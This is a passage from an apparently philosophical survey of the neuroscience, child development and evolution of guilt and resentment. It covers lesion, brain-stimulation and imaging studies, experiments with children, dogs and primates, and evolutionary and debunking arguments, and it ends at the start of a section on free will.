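| Brain damage | People who have lost tissue in a region with people who have not | Normal guilt depends on that region. |
| Brain stimulation | People with and without a temporary change in a region's activity | Activity in that region influences guilt. |
| Brain imaging | Activity when people probably feel guilty with activity when they probably don't | Activity in that region is correlated with guilt, and may cause it, result from it or do neither. |

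### Patients who give less

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the front of the brain, near the midline. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that early case studies found profound changes in patients' personality and behaviour after damage there. Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage*, tried to measure one of these changes. Six patients with damage to the region played three games:

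- *Dictator game:* One player decides how to split a sum of money, and the other has no say.
- *Ultimatum game:* One player proposes a split. If the other rejects it, neither gets anything.
- *Trust game:* An investor hands money to a second player. The money grows, and the second player decides how much to give back.

Krajbich and colleagues then used each person's choices to estimate how much she disliked unequal outcomes. A standard formula of this kind for two players is:

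U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

U is the value of an outcome to the player, x is what she gets and y is what the other player gets. The envy parameter, α, is how strongly U falls when she gets less than the other player, and the guilt parameter, β, is how strongly it falls when she gets more.

Suppose Ana has ten points and Ben has none. Each point she gives him lowers her total by one and narrows the gap by two.

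| | Ana keeps all ten | Ana gives Ben one |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.3 | 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 | 9 − 0.3 × 8 = 6.6 |
| β = 0.6 | 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 | 9 − 0.6 × 8 = 4.2 |

Giving a point changes U by 2β − 1, so Ana gives only if β is more than one half. The same calculation applies to each further point until she and Ben have the same number, so she will give him either five points or none.

The patients gave away significantly less than the comparison group, were less trustworthy, and had a lower estimated guilt parameter. They did not seem confused about the games, since they had normal expectations about what other people would do and their choices were no more erratic than anyone else's.

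Despite its name, the guilt parameter measures only a dislike of being ahead. The formula has no term for promises, fault or wrongdoing. Suppose that Ana has four points, Ben has six, and she has promised him one of hers. If she gave it to him, she would lose a point and fall further behind. The formula therefore predicts that she will break her promise, however high her guilt parameter is. A person could also have a high guilt parameter because she likes being generous. Krajbich and colleagues claim only that the parameter reflects behaviour that guilt normally produces.

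The result is still evidence that part of guilt's functional role depends on this region, since guilty people usually give something up to make amends. It does not show that the region produces guilt by itself, just as blindness after optic nerve damage does not show that the optic nerves produce sight by themselves. The study also had only six patients, and Schneider and Koenigs caution that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is not a single discrete structure and that damage to it varies from patient to patient.

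### Patients who reject unfair offers

If damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex weakened guilt but not resentment, the two emotions would have to depend on partly different mechanisms. Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, tested patients with this damage in the ultimatum game, where they responded to proposals for splitting ten dollars. The patients rejected offers more often than the comparison groups did when the other player would have kept seven, eight or nine dollars.

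A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In the formula, accepting one dollar while the other player keeps nine is worth 1 − 8α and rejecting it is worth 0, so a player rejects the offer if her envy parameter, α, is more than one eighth. For an offer of three dollars, the threshold rises to three quarters. These patients therefore chose as if they had more envy than other people, while those in the other study chose as if they had less guilt.

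The damage does not necessarily increase resentment. People can envy someone for having more than they do, however she got it, but they resent her only if they think she has treated them badly. Koenigs and Tranel also suggest that the region helps people regulate their emotions. If so, a patient who received an insulting offer might resent it no more than anyone else but find it harder to restrain himself. Krajbich and colleagues, who also used the ultimatum game, described their patients' insensitivity as specific to guilt.

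*The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) describes another puzzle about patients with this damage. When asked about moral dilemmas, they were readier than other people to approve of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save several others, which suggests weaker emotional reactions. But they also rejected more unfair offers, which suggests stronger ones, so the damage can't simply weaken emotions. The difference may be because the patients played the game for real money, whereas in the dilemmas they only said what someone ought to do.

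*Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* (2026) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which healthy people responded to offers for themselves and on behalf of others. Unfair offers activated the anterior insula, a fold of tissue deep in each side of the brain, whoever the victim was. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded only when the player was the victim, and more strongly to offers that the player went on to reject. Patients with damage to this region reject *more* unfair offers, so people don't need it intact in order to reject them. It may be active because the player is trying to control her anger, though from the scans alone we might guess that it produces resentment, as opposed to indignation on someone else's behalf.

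There is some evidence that guilt and resentment depend on partly different processes in the brain, but the games measure both emotions too indirectly to establish this. Such a difference would not be surprising, because although Strawson traced both emotions to demands for goodwill, many people make such demands on others more readily than on themselves.

### Changing brain activity for a few minutes

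Patients may have differed from other people before their injuries, and their brains may have adapted since. Researchers can avoid both problems with *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, in which magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head change how neurons beneath the coil fire.

In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex* (2006), Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues used brain stimulation on people playing the ultimatum game. According to Biello's report in Scientific American, 52 young men considered offers of between four and ten Swiss francs out of 20. Some received stimulation that suppressed the right side of the prefrontal cortex, others the left, and a control group received none. Almost 45% of the men in the right-side group accepted the most unfair offers, compared with about 15% in the left-side group and 9% in the control group. The difference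 between the right-side and left-side groups suggests that the effect did not come merely from having a coil against the head.

Knoch and colleagues also found that the men who received right-side stimulation still judged such offers very unfair. They apparently recognised the unfairness but were less willing to give up money to punish it. Someone who saw only their choices would assign them a low envy parameter and might conclude that they hardly minded. The patients with a low guilt parameter might similarly have thought it wrong to keep so much money and kept it anyway.

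This result is compatible with a functional account of resentment, because a person may be able to recognise unfair treatment even when the usual link between recognising it and acting on it is weak. But a theory of resentment has to describe recognition and action as separate parts of its role.

*Prefrontal-Dependent and Gender-Specific Modulation of Guilt Emotion on Human Early Visual Perception* (Sun and Chen, 2025) used brain stimulation to study guilt. In the main experiment, a female participant and a female partner estimated numbers of dots on a screen. In the first round, both did well enough for the participant to earn a bonus. In the second round, the partner was due to receive the bonus, but the participant learned that her poor performance had cost her partner the money. She then rated how guilty she felt, from one to seven.

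Eighteen women did this twice, at least a week apart, once with ten minutes of pulses to reduce activity in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the front of the brain, and once with a sham version. They reported significantly less guilt after the real stimulation. If the stimulation had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Among 18 other women, whose partners had won the bonus, the stimulation had no significant effect on guilt ratings.

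Participants may rate their guilt as they think the researchers expect, so a less obvious measure is useful. Sun and Chen also tested the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which the same circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. In an earlier experiment, guilty participants experienced a stronger illusion when the central circle contained their partner's face, perhaps because they avoided looking at the face. In the main experiment, real stimulation weakened the illusion in the guilty group but not in the other.

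This is the most direct evidence here that changing a person's brain can change how guilty she feels. But the study tested only a few young women. The researchers excluded men because the earlier effect on the illusion had not been significant in them. Unlike Knoch and colleagues, they did not stimulate a second region for comparison, so disrupting some other area might have had the same effect. Sun and Chen also recommend that future studies do more to separate guilt from the emotions that accompany it.

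### A pattern that detects fresh guilt

Most imaging studies of guilt use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity. Several have found activity in the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex when people feel guilty. But these regions also respond to pain and other unpleasant experiences, so activity there is weak evidence of guilt in particular.

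Yu, Koban and colleagues (2019), in *A generalizable multivariate brain pattern for interpersonal guilt*, looked for a pattern of guilt-related activity spread across many brain regions. They used scans of 24 students in Chongqing, China, who had estimated numbers of dots with a partner and believed the partner would receive electric shocks if either player made a mistake. The students reported the most guilt when they alone had been wrong, and less when both players had.

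The researchers found the pattern in three steps:

1. They divided each scan into small cubes, called voxels, and kept those in regions that earlier studies had linked with emotion.
2. A computer program compared scans from the two situations and gave each voxel a positive or negative weight. To score a scan, the program multiplied the activity in each voxel by its weight and added up the results. It chose weights that gave higher scores when the student alone had been wrong.
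3. To test the method, they trained the program on 23 students and asked it which of the remaining student's two scans showed more guilt. They repeated this for every student, and it was right for 21 of the 24.

The researchers then applied the pattern to scans from an earlier study in Geneva, Switzerland, in which 19 people played a similar game with a real friend, who sometimes received painful heat after a mistake. The pattern distinguished cases where the participant's mistake led to the friend's pain from cases where the friend's own mistake did, with 74% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, but with so few people the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Accuracy rose to 79%, which met that threshold, when the participant's harmful mistakes were compared with their correct answers.

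The pattern did not show how responsible people were for harmless mistakes, or whether a friend was in pain when the participant was not responsible. It also did not distinguish stronger from weaker pain, whether people felt the pain themselves or saw others suffer. So it was not merely detecting distress. In the Chongqing study, the pattern also helped to predict how much of the partner's pain a student would volunteer to take.

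However, the pattern did not detect remembered guilt. When 15 people in a study recalled episodes from their own lives, the pattern distinguished guilt from sadness with 33% accuracy and guilt from shame with 60% accuracy, and neither figure differed significantly from chance. This is a serious limitation because much guilt concerns the past. The pattern might not detect Ana's guilt when she sits in her kitchen thinking about Ben several hours after the match.

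Recalled guilt does seem to affect brain activity. Mclatchie, Giner-Sorolla and Derbyshire (2016), in *‘Imagined guilt’ vs ‘recollected guilt’*, scanned 20 students while they thought about times they had harmed someone, and about made-up wrongs they had rated as equally serious. Guilty memories produced more activity than neutral memories in several regions linked with emotion, including the insula and the amygdala. The made-up wrongs did not produce significantly more activity in these regions than neutral stories did. Real memories may therefore arouse guilt more reliably than imagination does, but Yu and colleagues' pattern does not detect recalled guilt.

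Yu and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects detecting that one has just hurt someone and deciding how to respond. This interpretation fits the evidence better than calling the pattern a signature of guilt in general. In their study, participants with a stronger pattern did not report more guilt, possibly because they rated their guilt after the scan or because the study was too small to show a connection.

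### Working backwards from a scan

In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) applied the pattern to a different situation. Participants met a friendly partner and then repeatedly chose between a safe sum of money and a lottery. Sometimes the participant chose for both of them, and sometimes the partner appeared to choose, though a computer actually did. The lottery gave each of them a separate, even chance of a good or bad result. Participants rated their happiness every two rounds.

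When the partner got a bad result, participants were less happy if they had chosen the lottery themselves than if the partner had chosen it. Gädeke and colleagues call this extra drop in happiness the "guilt effect". On average, participants' brain responses to these bad results resembled Yu and colleagues' pattern. But people whose responses resembled it more did not show a larger guilt effect; the correlation was almost zero.

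Nobody asked the participants whether they felt guilty. Gädeke and colleagues acknowledge that the participants might have felt empathy, regret or disappointment instead, but cite the resemblance as one reason to believe they felt guilt. This is a *reverse inference*, from a brain response to the mental state that usually accompanies it. Its strength depends partly on how likely guilt was before considering the brain response.

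Suppose a pattern of brain activity appears in three quarters of people who feel guilty and one quarter of people who don't. If 200 out of 400 people feel guilty, 150 of them will show the pattern, along with 50 of the others, so someone who shows it has a 75% chance of feeling guilty. But if only 40 of the 400 feel guilty, 30 of them will show the pattern, along with 90 of the others, and the chance falls to 25%.

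These figures are invented, and the real ones are harder to estimate because Yu and colleagues mostly tested whether the pattern could be used to tell which of two scans from the same person showed more guilt. Most people would probably feel at least a little bad about losing a friendly partner's money, so Gädeke and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable, but it depends at least as much on what we already know about such situations as on the scans.

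### Sharing out the harm

Imaging researchers have also begun to examine how guilt differs from shame. Kurth objected that shame could play most of the role that some reductionists assign to guilt. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the detail reductionists need to answer him.

In Zhu and colleagues' game, each of 42 participants was one of four people estimating the number of dots. If any of the four made a mistake, a fifth person supposedly received an electric shock. The experimenters varied the strength of the shock and how many people had been wrong. Participants could then give the victim money, and after the scan they rated how guilty and ashamed they had felt.

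Stronger shocks increased guilt about three times as much as they increased shame. Being more responsible for the shock increased both emotions, but it increased shame more. Guilt was also more strongly associated with compensating the victim than shame was. So guilt and shame may depend on the same facts to different degrees, which would explain why they are hard to separate with questionnaires.

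Zhu and colleagues compared eight formulas for how much people paid. The best one was:

U = −|κ · H/W + η − D|

H is the level of harm, W is the number of people who made a mistake, and D is the amount the participant gives. κ and η vary from person to person. κ is how much she pays for each unit of her share of the harm, H/W, and η is an amount she pays regardless. U is highest when D equals κ · H/W + η. For example, if κ is 2, η is 1 and H is 4, a participant who made the only mistake will pay 9. If all four people made a mistake, she will pay 3.

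Activity in the striatum and posterior insula fell as the harm per wrongdoer rose. No region responded significantly to the level of harm alone. The researchers infer that people mentally divide the harm among those who caused it.

If that is right, we know how people decide what to pay, but not what they owe. Suppose that four people knowingly poison a man together. Each is probably more than a quarter as guilty as a lone poisoner, even if each *feels* only a quarter as guilty. To judge whether they feel too little guilt, we need to know how responsible each of them is, which we could not learn by averaging more brain scans.

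Seara-Cardoso, Sebastian and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, tested whether brain activity differs between feeling guilty and judging an act wrong. They asked 32 men to imagine committing everyday wrongs and rate how guilty they would feel. A second group of 32 people rated how wrong the same acts were. Both tasks activated much the same network of brain regions.

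In the first group, activity in the anterior insula followed the guilt ratings less closely in men with higher levels of certain psychopathic traits, such as deceitfulness. In the second group, these traits made no such difference for judgements of wrongness. This fits the common view that people with strong psychopathic traits know that an act is wrong but don't feel guilty about it.

The evidence is weak, however. Across the whole first group, the link between the insula and guilt was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of places examined. Mclatchie and colleagues' results also raise the question of whether imagining a wrong makes people feel guilty or just makes them think about guilt.

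### What the brain state represents

If better experiments identified a brain state that occurs whenever people feel guilty, neuroscientists would have good evidence about what realises guilt in humans. But they would still need a theory of content to say what the state represents.

Yu and colleagues' pattern could reflect the thought "I did wrong", "I hurt my partner" or "my partner may be angry with me". Experiments could help separate these possibilities. If the pattern appeared just as strongly when the partner could never learn who had made the mistake, it would be less likely to concern the partner's anger. Researchers could also compare careless mistakes with mistakes made despite taking care that caused the same pain.

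At present, harm explains the results about as well as wrongness does. Misjudging some dots is an honest mistake, and though a few participants may have thought they should have concentrated harder, none of them seems to have done anything wrong. Their guilt is more like a blameless driver's than Ana's. If correlation alone determined what a brain state represents, this pattern would probably represent having hurt someone.

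A better experiment could include real wrongs, but separating what is wrong from what the participants *think* is wrong would be much harder. People seldom feel guilty about wrongs they approve of, and they may feel guilty about harmless acts they were brought up to condemn, as the man with the Cuban sandwich does. Scans of guilty people would therefore tend to reflect their moral upbringing, even where what they were taught was mistaken.

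The scans also don't show whether guilt is correct. In Sun and Chen's experiment, the researchers had decided the scores in advance, so no participant's estimates had cost her partner the bonus. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the victim did not exist. Many of these people felt guilty about harm that never happened, while the participants in Geneva had friends who really felt painful heat. We could not use Yu and colleagues' pattern to tell whether a partner was really in pain. We would have to check what happened to the partner, and that still would not show whether anyone had done wrong.

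These experiments also do not show that guilt is an illusion. If stimulating Ana's brain made her feel less guilty about breaking her promise, that would not make it acceptable to break it, just as a drug that blurred her vision would not remove the furniture from the room.

### How a dualist can explain the same results

A dualist can accept all these findings. One traditional view is that the soul uses the brain as a pianist uses a piano. A good pianist plays badly on a damaged piano, and a remorseful soul might behave selfishly if it acted through a damaged brain. On this view, the patients who kept more money may have felt as guilty as anyone else.

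This explanation works best where researchers measured only what people did. It fits Sun and Chen's participants less well, since they said they *felt* less guilty, and breaking a piano does not make the pianist care less about music. The dualist could reply that the women's souls felt as guilty as before but the stimulation distorted their reports. But then Ana could not be sure how guilty she felt even when describing it sincerely, which undermines the first-person evidence dualists often rely on.

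A more plausible reply is that the brain also affects the soul. Light has to reach the eye before a person can see, and perhaps activity in the prefrontal cortex has to reach the soul before a person can feel guilty. But each new finding of this kind leaves less for the soul to do by itself. If the soul needs the brain to notice harm, feel bad about it and make amends, it is unclear what the soul contributes to guilt.

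Other dualists do not believe in souls. They hold that feelings are non-physical properties that brain states produce according to laws of nature. Like physicalists, they expect every change in Ana's guilt to go with a change in her brain. They disagree with physicalists about whether the brain state *is* her guilt or produces it, and a scanner would give the same reading either way.

The results therefore count against some kinds of dualism more than others. If Ana's mind is physical, her guilt can't change unless something physical does, so we would expect some changes to the brain to affect guilt. Someone who thinks the soul is largely independent of the brain has less reason to expect this, so finding such an effect favours physicalism a little over that view. It does not favour physicalism over a dualism in which natural laws link the mind to the brain, because both views predict that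 the right stimulation would make Ana feel less guilty about Ben.

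## Evidence from children, other animals and evolutionary models

Adults in experiments on guilt have had years of moral teaching, so it is hard to tell how much the emotion depends on having a concept of wrongdoing. Small children have had much less of this teaching, and other animals have had at most some training. If they feel something like guilt or resentment, part of each emotion may not require moral ideas.

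Young children and other animals can't tell us much about what they feel. A child who breaks a vase and bursts into tears may feel guilty, but she may only be sorry for the owner or afraid of being told off. Her behaviour is better evidence of guilt if she wouldn't behave this way when someone else had broken the vase, and if she tries to make things right when nobody is likely to punish her. Even then she may not feel what Ana feels, because it may not seem to her that she did *wrong*. Similarly, resentment has to depend on how someone has treated you, so if Ben were furious at a traffic jam, that would be frustration rather than resentment.

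Researchers try to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Behaviour | Rival explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A child repairs something broken. | Sympathy for the owner | The child broke it, or someone else did. |
| A child repairs something broken. | A general wish to fix things | The damage harms someone, or it harms nobody. |
| A dog cowers when its owner comes home. | Fear of scolding | The dog disobeyed, or the owner only thinks it did. |
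| A monkey refuses a piece of cucumber. | Disappointment at not getting a grape | Another monkey gets the grape, or the grape is merely in view. |

### The fallen tower

In *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior*, Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2016) made the first two comparisons with 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds. The Atlantic's *When Guilt Is Good* describes the set-up. Children played with a marble track beside a tower of blocks. An adult said she had built the tower with great care and asked them not to damage it. The researchers had rigged the game so that a marble knocked part of the tower over. The adult then said "Oh no" in a mildly sad voice and asked what had happened. The researchers varied whether the child or another adult seemed to have caused the accident, and whether it harmed anyone.

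Three-year-olds did the most to repair the damage when they had caused it and it had harmed someone. Sympathy alone can't explain this, because they did less when someone else had caused the same harm. A general wish to fix things can't explain it either, because they did less when the damage harmed nobody. Two-year-olds did more whenever the damage harmed someone, whoever had caused it. Yet Vaish reports in *Social Emotions and their Prosocial Functions in Early Childhood* that the two-year-olds had noticed who caused the accident, which the researchers could tell from where the children looked.

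In 2017 Robert Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello measured the pupils of 128 children of the same ages, because pupils widen when a person is aroused. Children who had accidentally harmed someone became calmer if they repaired the damage themselves, but not if someone else repaired it. Children who had not caused the harm became calmer either way. Vaish (2018) acknowledges in *The prosocial functions of early social emotions* that the effect was weaker in two-year-olds. Sympathy does not easily explain the effect, because the victim gets her property back whoever repairs it. But fear remains a possible explanation, because children who expect a telling-off might also want to put things right themselves.

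Vaish acknowledges that neither experiment measured guilt directly and concludes that the children felt guilt "or something close to it". She defines guilt as concern for a victim combined with awareness of having caused the harm. This definition does not mention fault, and the children were not at fault, since the researchers had arranged the accident. Some children may have thought they had broken a rule, because the adult had asked them not to damage the tower, but the experiment did not separate breaking a rule from causing harm.

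The results do help reductionists such as Gibbard and Nye, who need a kind of guilt that doesn't already contain the thought of having done wrong. By the age of three, children seem to have a state that plays much of guilt's functional role, and they plausibly acquire it before they have much idea of wrongness. A non-naturalist could agree and say that the idea of wrongness is what these children still have to learn.

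Young children also seem to notice whether an emotion is reasonable. Vaish describes an experiment in which three-year-olds watched an adult show the same distress when a box trapped either his hand or only his sleeve. They showed more concern and helped more quickly when his hand was trapped. They were therefore not responding to the distress alone, though they may simply know that trapped hands hurt. Being able to check someone's distress against its cause is a first step towards judging whether an emotion fits.

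There is less evidence about resentment. Janine Oostenbroek and Vaish had two adults accidentally tear a picture that a child had just drawn. Only one adult showed remorse. Five-year-olds were more forgiving of the remorseful adult when asked questions such as "Whom are you more upset with?", and they gave her more when sharing things out. Four-year-olds did the same only if she explicitly apologised. The damage was the same in either case, so five-year-olds' anger appears to depend partly on the other person's attitude, as we would expect from Strawson's account of resentment. The four-year-olds may just have learned that "sorry" is supposed to end a quarrel, since adults often tell children to say it.

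### The guilty look

Many owners believe their dogs look guilty after doing something forbidden. In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner told their dog not to eat a treat and left the room, and the dog then either ate the treat or did not get it. Horowitz told the owner, sometimes falsely, what the dog had done. Owners scolded the dogs they believed had disobeyed and greeted the others warmly. Horowitz counted behaviours that owners associate with guilt, such as looking away and lowering the head.

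Dogs that had eaten the treat showed no more of these behaviours than dogs that had not. Dogs showed more of these behaviours when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a larger effect on the dogs that had obeyed. The look is therefore a response to the owner. In a 2012 experiment by the applied ethologist Hecht and two colleagues, owners could not tell from a dog's greeting alone whether it had eaten forbidden food while they were away.

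Some owners say their dog looks guilty before they have scolded it or noticed anything wrong. A dog could do this without feeling guilt if it had learned that crumbs on the carpet are followed by shouting, no matter who left them.

The experiments show that the guilty look is poor evidence of guilt, but a dog might feel guilty without giving that look. Human guilt has no distinctive facial expression either. A test for guilt in dogs would need to be more like the tower experiment. For example, it could test whether a dog is friendlier to a companion it has hurt than to one that another dog has hurt.

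### Cucumbers and grapes

The best-known evidence of a sense of unfairness in animals comes from *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal. They taught brown capuchin monkeys to trade tokens for food. Capuchins much prefer grapes to cucumber, and each monkey could see what her partner received. *Yerkes study* (Duncan, 2003) reports how often the monkeys completed a trade for cucumber.

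| What happened next to the monkey | Completed exchanges |
|---|---|
| Her partner exchanged a token for cucumber. | 95% |
| Her partner exchanged a token for a grape. | 60% |
| Her partner got a grape for less work. | 20% |
| The experimenter put a grape in an empty enclosure. | 55% |

The last figure is a problem for the claim that the monkeys objected to unequal treatment. They refused cucumber about as often when nobody got the grape as when a partner earned it, so seeing a grape may have made cucumber less appealing. In *Brosnan and de Waal reply* (2004), the researchers answered that refusals became less frequent over time when the grape was merely visible but more frequent when a partner was getting it. They also said they had been looking for an evolutionary precursor of the human reaction, not the reaction itself. But they had tested only five monkeys, all female.

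Later experiments had mixed results. Of the five capuchin studies for which Ritov, Völter and colleagues, in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, obtained data, two had reported an aversion to unequal rewards, two had found none, and one had found it only in certain conditions. In their 2024 analysis, Ritov and colleagues combined the original records from 23 studies, which covered 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They asked three questions:

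1. *Did animals refuse more often when a partner got a better deal?* The odds of a refusal were about 1.3 times as high, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.
2. *Did they refuse more often when better food was on show, whether or not a partner got it?* The odds were about 1.7 times as high, and this result was statistically significant.
3. *When better food was on show, did it matter whether a partner got it?* The estimated difference was almost exactly zero.

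The third result is the most damaging, but its margin of error ran from about 0.7 to 1.4 times the odds, so a modest effect is still possible. Ritov and colleagues could not get data from seven eligible studies, only one of which had reported an aversion to unequal treatment. They also excluded studies of dogs, which used a different measure and have often found such an aversion. In experiments of the same type, humans do show a reaction to unequal treatment beyond disappointment. In every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give up a reward to avoid getting less than someone else.

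A few months later, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) reported a possible exception in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. They tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo and combined the results with those of an earlier study. The odds that a bonobo would exchange a token were about three times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got something better. In a second experiment, either a person or a machine handed out the food, and sometimes there was no partner. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave a partner the better food, but they showed no similar reaction when a person did. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this.

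If the bonobos resented unfair treatment, we would expect the opposite, since a machine can't show anyone disregard. In an earlier experiment, Jan Engelmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees did refuse more often when a person, rather than a machine, handed out the food, whether or not there was a partner. Researchers call this social disappointment and usually treat it as an alternative explanation to a sense of fairness. But it is closer to resentment than a dislike of inequality is. Ben resents Ana for failing to treat him as she should have, whether or not she gave someone else a lift. A chimpanzee that expects better from a person than from a machine may have a simple form of the same attitude. The chimpanzees may also have refused because they had learned that people, unlike machines, sometimes give in.

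The failure to confirm the capuchin result does not rule out resentment in other animals, because the experiments mostly tested a reaction that resentment does not require. But there is no good evidence so far that any of these animals thinks someone has wronged it.

### Why guilt might have spread

It is easy to see how fear helped our ancestors survive. Ramsey and Deem point out in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt* that guilt is more puzzling, because someone who was good at hiding his misdeeds might do very well without it.

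One common answer is that the prospect of guilt stops people from cheating. The economist Robert Frank argued that guilt and similar emotions make people reliable partners, so others choose to work with them. Richard Joyce and Scott James describe guilt as a kind of self-punishment that counteracts the temptation to break rules. Ramsey and Deem accept this as a partial explanation, but object that it doesn't show why people feel guilty *after* doing wrong, when it is too late to resist the temptation. Such guilt can make people withdraw from others or become ill, and showing it gives enemies a chance to take advantage of them.

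Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrongdoer loses 4 units of benefit by showing guilt and gains 10 if she is forgiven, and that showing guilt raises her chance of forgiveness by *p*. Showing guilt benefits her on average only if 10*p* is greater than 4, so *p* must be more than 0.4. In a group where nobody yet responds to guilt, *p* is zero, so a tendency to show guilt would die out.

Ramsey and Deem propose that empathy made *p* high enough. In Kurth's account of the mechanism, a wrongdoer who expresses guilt shows her companions that she is in pain. If they already feel empathy, her pain is unpleasant for them too. This makes them less angry and gives them a motive to end her pain, which they can do by letting her back into the group. For this to work, empathy must have evolved before guilt.

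Ramsey and Deem cite research on trials as modern evidence that expressing guilt can benefit wrongdoers. Signs of remorse make a conviction more likely but generally lead to a lighter sentence. Kurth replies that some of these studies described a defendant who sobbed or had "downcast eyes and a trembling voice", which sounds more like shame. He makes a similar objection to the whole proposal. Shame probably evolved after empathy and before guilt, so companions' empathy could already have helped ashamed wrongdoers back into the group. This leaves it unclear why natural selection would have produced a second painful emotion with nearly the same function. Evolution sometimes adds a backup to an existing signal, but Kurth answers that culture could have added this one.

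On Kurth's alternative account, gossip and scolding were enough to keep occasional offenders in line while people lived in small groups. These methods worked less well as societies grew, and guilt helped to compensate. People were already inclined to take back those who showed shame, so they responded to guilt the same way.

Research on children does not settle this dispute. Kurth relies partly on the fact that children experience shame before guilt, but the order in which abilities appear in childhood is weak evidence of the order in which they evolved. Babies smile long before they walk, for example, but nobody infers that our ancestors smiled before they walked. Vaish's experiments show that signs of remorse soften children's anger, as Ramsey and Deem's proposal requires. But this response may be learned, since four-year-olds needed to hear an apology, which adults teach, and even three-year-olds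 have had time to learn what people expect after an accident.

On both accounts, guilt spread because it helped people's relationships. Neither account refers to whether the people who felt guilty had really done wrong, and some philosophers think this is a reason to distrust guilt.

### The debunking argument

Sharon Street developed the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). It is about values in general, but it can be applied to guilt:

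1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value and condemn, and therefore what they feel guilty about.
2. Suppose that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Either selection favoured our attitudes because they matched these facts, or it favoured them for some other reason.
3. It favoured them for another reason. People who were disposed to look after their children and keep their partners' trust left more descendants. This explains our attitudes without mentioning moral facts, so it is a better explanation than one that adds them.
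4. So if our guilt matches independent moral facts, that is a remarkable coincidence.

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Those females might feel guilty about sparing them.

Rosenberg uses similar premises to conclude that no morality is correct. Street instead rejects the assumption that moral facts are independent of our attitudes. If what is wrong depends on what we value, it is no coincidence that we are often right about it. Expressivists can also avoid positing a coincidence, because they don't think guilt has to match an independent fact.

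The first premise would need revising if Kurth is right that guilt is a product of culture. The revision may not help a realist much, because customs can also spread by being useful. But people also change their customs by arguing about them, as opponents of slavery did, and a realist can hope that some of those arguments moved people closer to the truth.

A reductionist can reject the third premise. If wrongness is a kind of needless harm, then our ancestors may have benefited from guilt *because* it alerted them to wrongs. They could repair a relationship only if they noticed that they had hurt their partner, just as the three-year-olds noticed that they had knocked down someone's tower. Guilt would still be unreliable in some cases. For example, people might feel too little guilt about hurting strangers, because selection would have done little to favor it.

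Street replies that we have to use our moral judgements to decide *which* natural property wrongness is. Darwin's bee-like people could identify wrongness with whatever weakens the hive and conclude that they detect it well. This is a serious difficulty for a reductionist who wants wrongness to be the same for every possible creature, but less so for one who says that "wrong", as we use it, refers to the property our moral practice has been tracking. That answer leads back to Moral Twin Earth, though, because the bee-like people would mean something else by "wrong" when they seemed to disagree with us.

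Non-naturalists who think wrongness has no effects can't say that it influenced evolution. David Enoch has offered them another explanation of why our values match the moral facts. Natural selection inclines creatures to value whatever helps them survive, so if survival is usually good, their values will tend to be roughly correct even though the moral facts never affected them. If cooperation is good too, guilt about betraying a partner will often be correct for the same reason.

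The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes survival is good, a belief that selection would have given us whether or not it was true. He can answer that any defence of a human ability must assume something, just as we can't show that our eyes are reliable without using them. But biologists explain why we have eyes by saying that they detect nearby objects, and this supports our trust in them. The evolutionary explanation of guilt offers no similar support unless we add a moral assumption. The bee-like people could add a different one, that the good of the hive comes first, and reach an equally reassuring conclusion about their own guilt. Enoch's reply shows that a non-naturalist's beliefs can fit together, but it gives little help to someone who already doubts them.

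Street's argument starts from an explanation of why people feel guilt, so it gives no reason to doubt that they do. It also allows that guilt is sometimes correct, just as a stopped watch is sometimes right. But if you know the watch has stopped, you can't use it to tell the time. If Ana accepted the argument and still believed in independent moral facts, she would have to admit that she couldn't tell whether her guilt was correct. She would have no new reason to doubt that she had promised Ben a lift or that he had waited for it.

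## Whether physical causation makes guilt and resentment mistaken

Evolutionary arguments against guilt start from the causes of the emotion. An older argument starts from the causes of the act. If Ana's mind is physical, her decision to stay at home was an event in her brain. That event had causes, which had earlier causes, and the chain goes back to before she was born. Many people conclude that she can't really deserve to suffer for her decision. The argument has five steps:

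1. When Ana feels guilty, she sees herself as deserving to suffer for staying at home.
2. A person deserves to suffer for an act only if she is its ultimate source, meaning that the act does not trace back to factors beyond her control.
3. If Ana's mind is physical, either earlier causes settled that she would stay at home or chance played a part.
4. Ana controlled neither chance nor what happened before her birth, so she was not the ultimate source of staying at home.
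5. So she does not deserve to suffer, and her guilt is inaccurate. The same is true of everyone else's guilt.

Unlike error theory, this argument is compatible with Ana having done wrong. But Ben's resentment would be inaccurate too if it includes the thought that Ana deserves his anger.

### Whether a soul would help

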